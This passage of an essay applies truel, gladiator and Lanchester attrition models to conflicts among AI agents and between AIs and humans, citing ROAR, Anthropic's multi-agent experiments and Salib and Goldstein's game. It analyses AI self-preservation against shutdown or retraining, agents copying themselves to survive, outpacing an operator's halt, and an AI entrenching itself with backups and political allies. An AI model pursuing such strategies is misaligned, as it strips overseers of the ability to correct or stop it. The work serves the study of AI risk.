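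The random-order truel can account for speed with a small change. Suppose each agent attacks at random moments, at its own average rate. Its chance of making the next hit is then proportional to its hits per minute, which is its accuracy multiplied by its attacks per minute. All the random-order formulas still hold with hits per minute in place of accuracy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but attacks once every three minutes makes 0.3 hits per minute. One that succeeds 40% of the time but attacks once a minute makes 0.4, so it is more dangerous.

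As in the ordinary random-order truel, the weakest agent has no reason to hold fire. It may have a reason if agents need time to recover after attacking, because an agent that has just attacked cannot respond immediately.

How much speed matters depends on the task. At 40 milliseconds, Gemini's success rate fell from 70% to 5% in ROAR's cooperative level, but only from 45% to 40% in a building game, and it did not fall in a cooking game. Locking an account may be closer to building than to shooting, because an account does not move while an agent thinks, although a slow agent could still lose its own access in the meantime.

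ROAR gives no evidence on whom agents choose to attack. The prompt told them to engage every opponent "without hesitation", and the results do not break down shots by target.

### When winning a fight weakens the winner

A truel player loses no strength by making a hit, but in a different game, fighting uses up strength. Three gladiators have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. On each turn, one of them must fight another. The weaker one dies, and the stronger one loses as much strength as the weaker one had.

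| First fight | Strength left to its winner | Last gladiator standing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 against 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 against 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 against 3 | 1 | 5 |

Whoever stays out of the first fight wins the game. The gladiator whose turn comes first must fight, so it cannot win, but it decides which of the others wins. Game designers call such a player a kingmaker.

The same thing happens with any three strengths as long as no gladiator is stronger than the other two combined. With strengths of 3, 4 and 8, the strongest wins whatever anyone does, because it can beat the other two one after the other and still have 1 left.

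In the fixed-order truel, only the weakest player could safely wait, but all three gladiators would wait if the rules let them, because starting a fight is fatal. If peace had any value to them, none would attack. An agent that neglects its own defences or exhausts its budget to lock out a rival is in the same position.

Partial damage has a similar effect. In ROAR, each player has 100 points of health and a hit from another player removes about 20, so a kill usually takes five hits. Suppose this rule applied to the random-order truel with accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and that A aimed at B while B and C aimed at A until A or B was out.

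| Hits needed to remove a player | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 35% | 36% |
| 5 | 14% | 25% | 61% |

C does much better because it enters the final duel unharmed, against an opponent that has usually taken several hits. If the opponent were also unharmed, the five-hit rule would hurt C, because luck matters less in a longer duel. When both players start unharmed, one that hits twice as often as its opponent wins 67% of one-hit duels and 86% of five-hit duels.

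On a server, damage can also be temporary, as when Mythos agents reversed their lockouts. Suppose a locked-out agent finds a way back after ten minutes on average, with the same chance of success in every minute. It then has about a 0.25% chance of staying locked out for a full hour. If the job takes an hour of undisturbed work, a single successful attack almost never gives the attacker enough time to finish, and an agreement is worth much more.

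### Forces that wear each other down

The gladiators still fight one at a time. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester described battles in which both sides suffer losses continuously. Let A and B now stand for the sizes of two forces, and let a and b be the rates at which one unit of each destroys the enemy. Then

dA/dt = −b × B and dB/dt = −a × A.

Under Lanchester's square law, a × A² − b × B² stays the same throughout the battle, so A wins if a × A² is greater than b × B². Size counts for more than effectiveness because a larger force both does more damage and spreads its losses over more units. If all units are equally effective, a force of 5 that destroys a force of 4 has 3 left, whereas the gladiator had 1.

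Lanchester's model can also describe attacks on computer networks, as *Optimising structure in a networked Lanchester Model for Fires and Manoeuvre* (2021) notes. The size of a force might then be the number of machines or running processes an agent controls.

*Lanchester Model for Three-Way Combat* (Kress, Caulkins and colleagues, 2017) adds a third force. Each force divides its fire between its two opponents in fixed proportions. When one force is gone, the other two direct all their remaining fire at each other. The winner depends on the forces' initial sizes, how effective each is against each opponent, and how each divides its fire.

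With equally effective forces of 5, 4 and 3, the choice of targets alone can change the result:

| How A (5), B (4) and C (3) fire | Result |
|---|---|
| All divide their fire equally | A wins with 2.7 left |
| A fires at B, and B and C fire at A | C wins with 2.3 left |
| A and B fire at each other, and C holds fire | Nobody wins |

The second row uses the truel's strongest-opponent strategy, and again the weakest player wins. In the third row, A destroys B and has 3 left. A and C are then equally strong, so they destroy each other. C does better by firing at A than by waiting, as in the random-order truel.

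A is also a kingmaker. It cannot survive if B and C both fire at it, but it can make B win by firing at C instead of B. Kress and colleagues found regions of starting sizes in which one force cannot win but decides who does. They also found that a force can benefit when one of its rivals becomes more effective against the other. Once that rival is already effective, a further increase helps the first force almost as much as it helps the rival.

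These results assume that nobody changes target during the battle. In the second row, A and B keep fighting each other while C stays at full strength. When A is down to 1 and B to 2, C is as large as both together. If A and B notice this, they turn on C before it gets further ahead.

Kress, Lin and MacKay (2018), in *The Attrition Dynamics of Multilateral War*, let the forces change targets at any time. Each force tries to maximize its own survivors minus its enemies' survivors. In equilibrium, a force that can beat all the others combined wins. If there is no such force, all of them are destroyed, because all the others attack any force that comes close to winning. With three equally effective forces, one must be larger than the other two together to win, which is the same condition as for the gladiators.

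The weakest force therefore loses its advantage when the others can react. Kress, Lin and MacKay restored it by giving the forces a different goal. If each force tries only to slow its own losses, the two strongest can settle into fighting each other, since each is the other's greatest danger, and neither attacks the weakest. The truel's best-known result thus depends on players caring about their own safety rather than their relative position.

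The truel is the better model for an agent with one account, because a single lockout can be decisive. Lanchester's equations suit an agent that runs hundreds of processes and loses them gradually, but they leave out chance. Kress and colleagues note that such models also omit what each side knows about the situation.

### More than one kind of capability

ROAR shows how poorly a single number can describe an agent. Gemma 4 E4B was the fastest model in the first tournament, but its shooting accuracy rounds to zero in every version of the game. In a separate test, Gemini took about 1.5 seconds to decide from a text description of the game alone, and about 3 seconds when it also saw the screen. In turn-based play, 11% of its shots hit with text alone, compared with 82% when it also had the screen. At 250 milliseconds, when the game did not wait for it, the figures were 5% and 61%, so the faster,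 text-only version was still less accurate.

More information is not always worth the delay. Adding depth measurements and sound raised Gemini's cooperative score from 0.78 to 0.85 in turn-based play, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 at 250 milliseconds. In the Four Bridges game, however, knowing which room was fatal mattered far more than speed.

The truel also leaves out how well an agent avoids being hit, so two agents with similar shooting accuracy look nearly identical in it. At 250 milliseconds, Qwen 3.5 27B and the simple bot had shooting accuracies of 29% and 31%. When one of the game's gun turrets locked onto them, it hit Qwen 56% of the time and the bot 28%.

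A truel can allow for this by giving each player a separate accuracy against each opponent, as the three-way Lanchester model does. Suppose that B and C both aim at A in the random-order truel, and that each opponent has some accuracy against A. To choose a target, A can work out the following for each:

opponent's accuracy × (opponent's accuracy + A's accuracy against that opponent).

A should aim at the opponent with the higher result. Suppose B's accuracy is 0.6, C's is 0.4, and A hits C 80% of the time. C's result is then 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48, and B's is higher as long as A hits B more than 20% of the time. A should therefore attack B first unless B is at least four times as hard to hit as C, so the advice to attack the most dangerous opponent holds even when that opponent is a fair amount harder to hit.

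### Copies that make the same choice

Testing for an equilibrium means changing one player's strategy while the others keep theirs, but copies of one model may never change strategy one at a time. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate, the agents could talk to one another. They settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which ruined their rewards.

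Copies that know they will choose alike should find peace easier, because none of them can attack while the others hold fire. If three equally skilled copies fight to the end and the order of turns is random, each can expect to win a third of the time. They should prefer peace whenever it is worth more than a one-in-three chance of winning. Anthropic's agents show that acting alike does not guarantee peace. A copy also has to recognize that it can predict the others' choices from its own.

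Identical agents can do damage without attacking anyone. In another experiment, agents competed to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they all wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs. In a truel, an attack harms only its target, so the players cannot together destroy what they are competing for.

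Copies can also share mistakes. Suppose B and C must work out from the logs which rival is strongest, and each has a 70% chance of correctly choosing A. If they judge independently, both overlook A 9% of the time and both attack it 49% of the time. If they are copies that read the same logs and reach the same answer, both overlook A 30% of the time and both attack it 70% of the time. A faces the same number of attackers on average, but with copies it more often faces two or none.

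Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave more alike than people would.

The simplest way to model very similar agents is to count them as one. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. If B and C were one player in the truel with accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, A would still win 29% of the time, but B and C would win the other 71% together without fighting a final duel. Copies with conflicting orders, like the three agents on Anthropic's shared server, are still separate players.

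### Players that people can copy, restart or stop

The number of players in a truel can only fall from three, but it can rise in a conflict between software agents if one can copy itself. An agent that starts a second copy may survive the loss of the first, and its rivals face an extra opponent. Under Lanchester's square law, doubling the number of copies increases an agent's fighting strength as much as making each copy four times as effective. The ability to make copies may therefore matter more in a long conflict than skill at each attack.

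A human operator can also halt all the agents, but is less likely to do so in time when the agents can lock each other out quickly. Suppose that three equally skilled agents fight in turns, and that after each turn the operator has a 5% chance of noticing and halting them all. If 10% of attacks succeed, the operator stops 55% of fights before anyone wins. If 80% of attacks succeed, the operator stops only 7%.

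Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, model a game between humans and AIs in which each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack is any attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting down or retraining an AI counts as one. They leave out limited attacks because the other side could recover and strike back. They focus on AIs of roughly human ability whose goals conflict with ours. Such AIs might win a conflict but could not be sure of it.

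If both sides ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would get more if neither did.

Salib and Goldstein propose changing the payoffs by giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to attack would be useless, because nobody would be left to enforce it after an attack. But people and AIs could make many small trades, and both would lose the expected gains if either destroyed the other. With the payoffs above, peace becomes an equilibrium once trade makes it worth more than 5,000 to each side. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring the other side.

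Treating each side as one player follows earlier models of war between states. Salib and Goldstein say this may also be accurate, because the first AGI could discourage investment in others. If there were several rival AIs, an attacker that defeated one would still have to face the others. Suppose the winner of a one-sided attack had probability q of surviving a third player. The attack would be worth 5,000 × q, so peace would be better if q were below 0.6. A third player could therefore make peace possible without any trade.

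A later extension of the model changes who the players are and how much they depend on each other. In the last two rows of this table, the human side is a single AI company.

| Situation | AI's payoff if only it attacks | Human side's payoff if only it attacks | Each side's payoff from peace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | Both attack |
| AI manages part of the economy | 4,000 | 3,000 | 3,500 | Both attack |
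| AI and the economy rely heavily on each other | 3,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | Peace or both attack |
| New AI depends on its developer | 1,500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | Peace or both attack |
| AI can manage without its developer | 5,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | Both attack |

In the second and last rows, only the AI gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. The human side would prefer peace but attacks because it expects the AI to attack. B did the same in the truel when A had too much to gain from breaking the peace. The last two rows suggest that a developer has only a limited time to establish cooperation before the AI can manage without cooperating.

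When AI and the economy rely heavily on each other, the players can also reach an equilibrium in which both choose at random whether to attack, the human side attacking 67% of the time and the AI 80%. The extension treats this as a pessimistic result, but the same figures can also be read as a sign that peace could survive a lot of mistrust. The human side does best to keep the peace unless it thinks the AI is more than 80% likely to attack, and the AI does best to keep the peace unless it thinks the human side is more than 67% likely to attack.

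The extension also gives the AI a middle option between attacking and doing nothing, which is to make itself too useful to remove while building up backups and political allies. This would protect the AI without an open fight, but it would also gradually weaken people's ability to stop it. Every game still has only two players. The extension leaves games with three or four to future work, so it does not test whether a third player would protect the peace.

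### Why keep the simple model?

These richer models are harder to interpret. In ROAR, the agents differed in speed, eyesight, aim and judgement, so a match result alone could not show which of these mattered. Wang and colleagues had to slow down one model artificially to isolate the effect of delay. In a truel, one can change a single assumption and see what follows, which is how one can tell that the weakest player's reason to hold fire comes from the order of turns.

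Kress, Lin and MacKay did the same with their own model, changing only what the forces wanted. Readers who expect the weakest agent to win can therefore ask whether its rivals care only about their own losses or also about who is getting ahead. In a detailed simulation, the weakest agent could win or lose without it being clear that its rivals' goals were the reason.

Simple models are much less reliable as forecasts. Kress, Lin and MacKay cautiously applied theirs to the civil war in Syria. They suggested the war would continue until every side was exhausted, unless there was a political agreement or an outside power made one side dominant, as they thought Russia's support might do for the Assad government. Rebels overthrew that government in December 2024. The model could not represent an army that stops fighting before its enemies have destroyed it.

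Salib and Goldstein also call their model a simplification. It is useful because it makes disagreements specific. Someone who expects humans and AIs to live in peace has to say which payoff is wrong or which player is missing.
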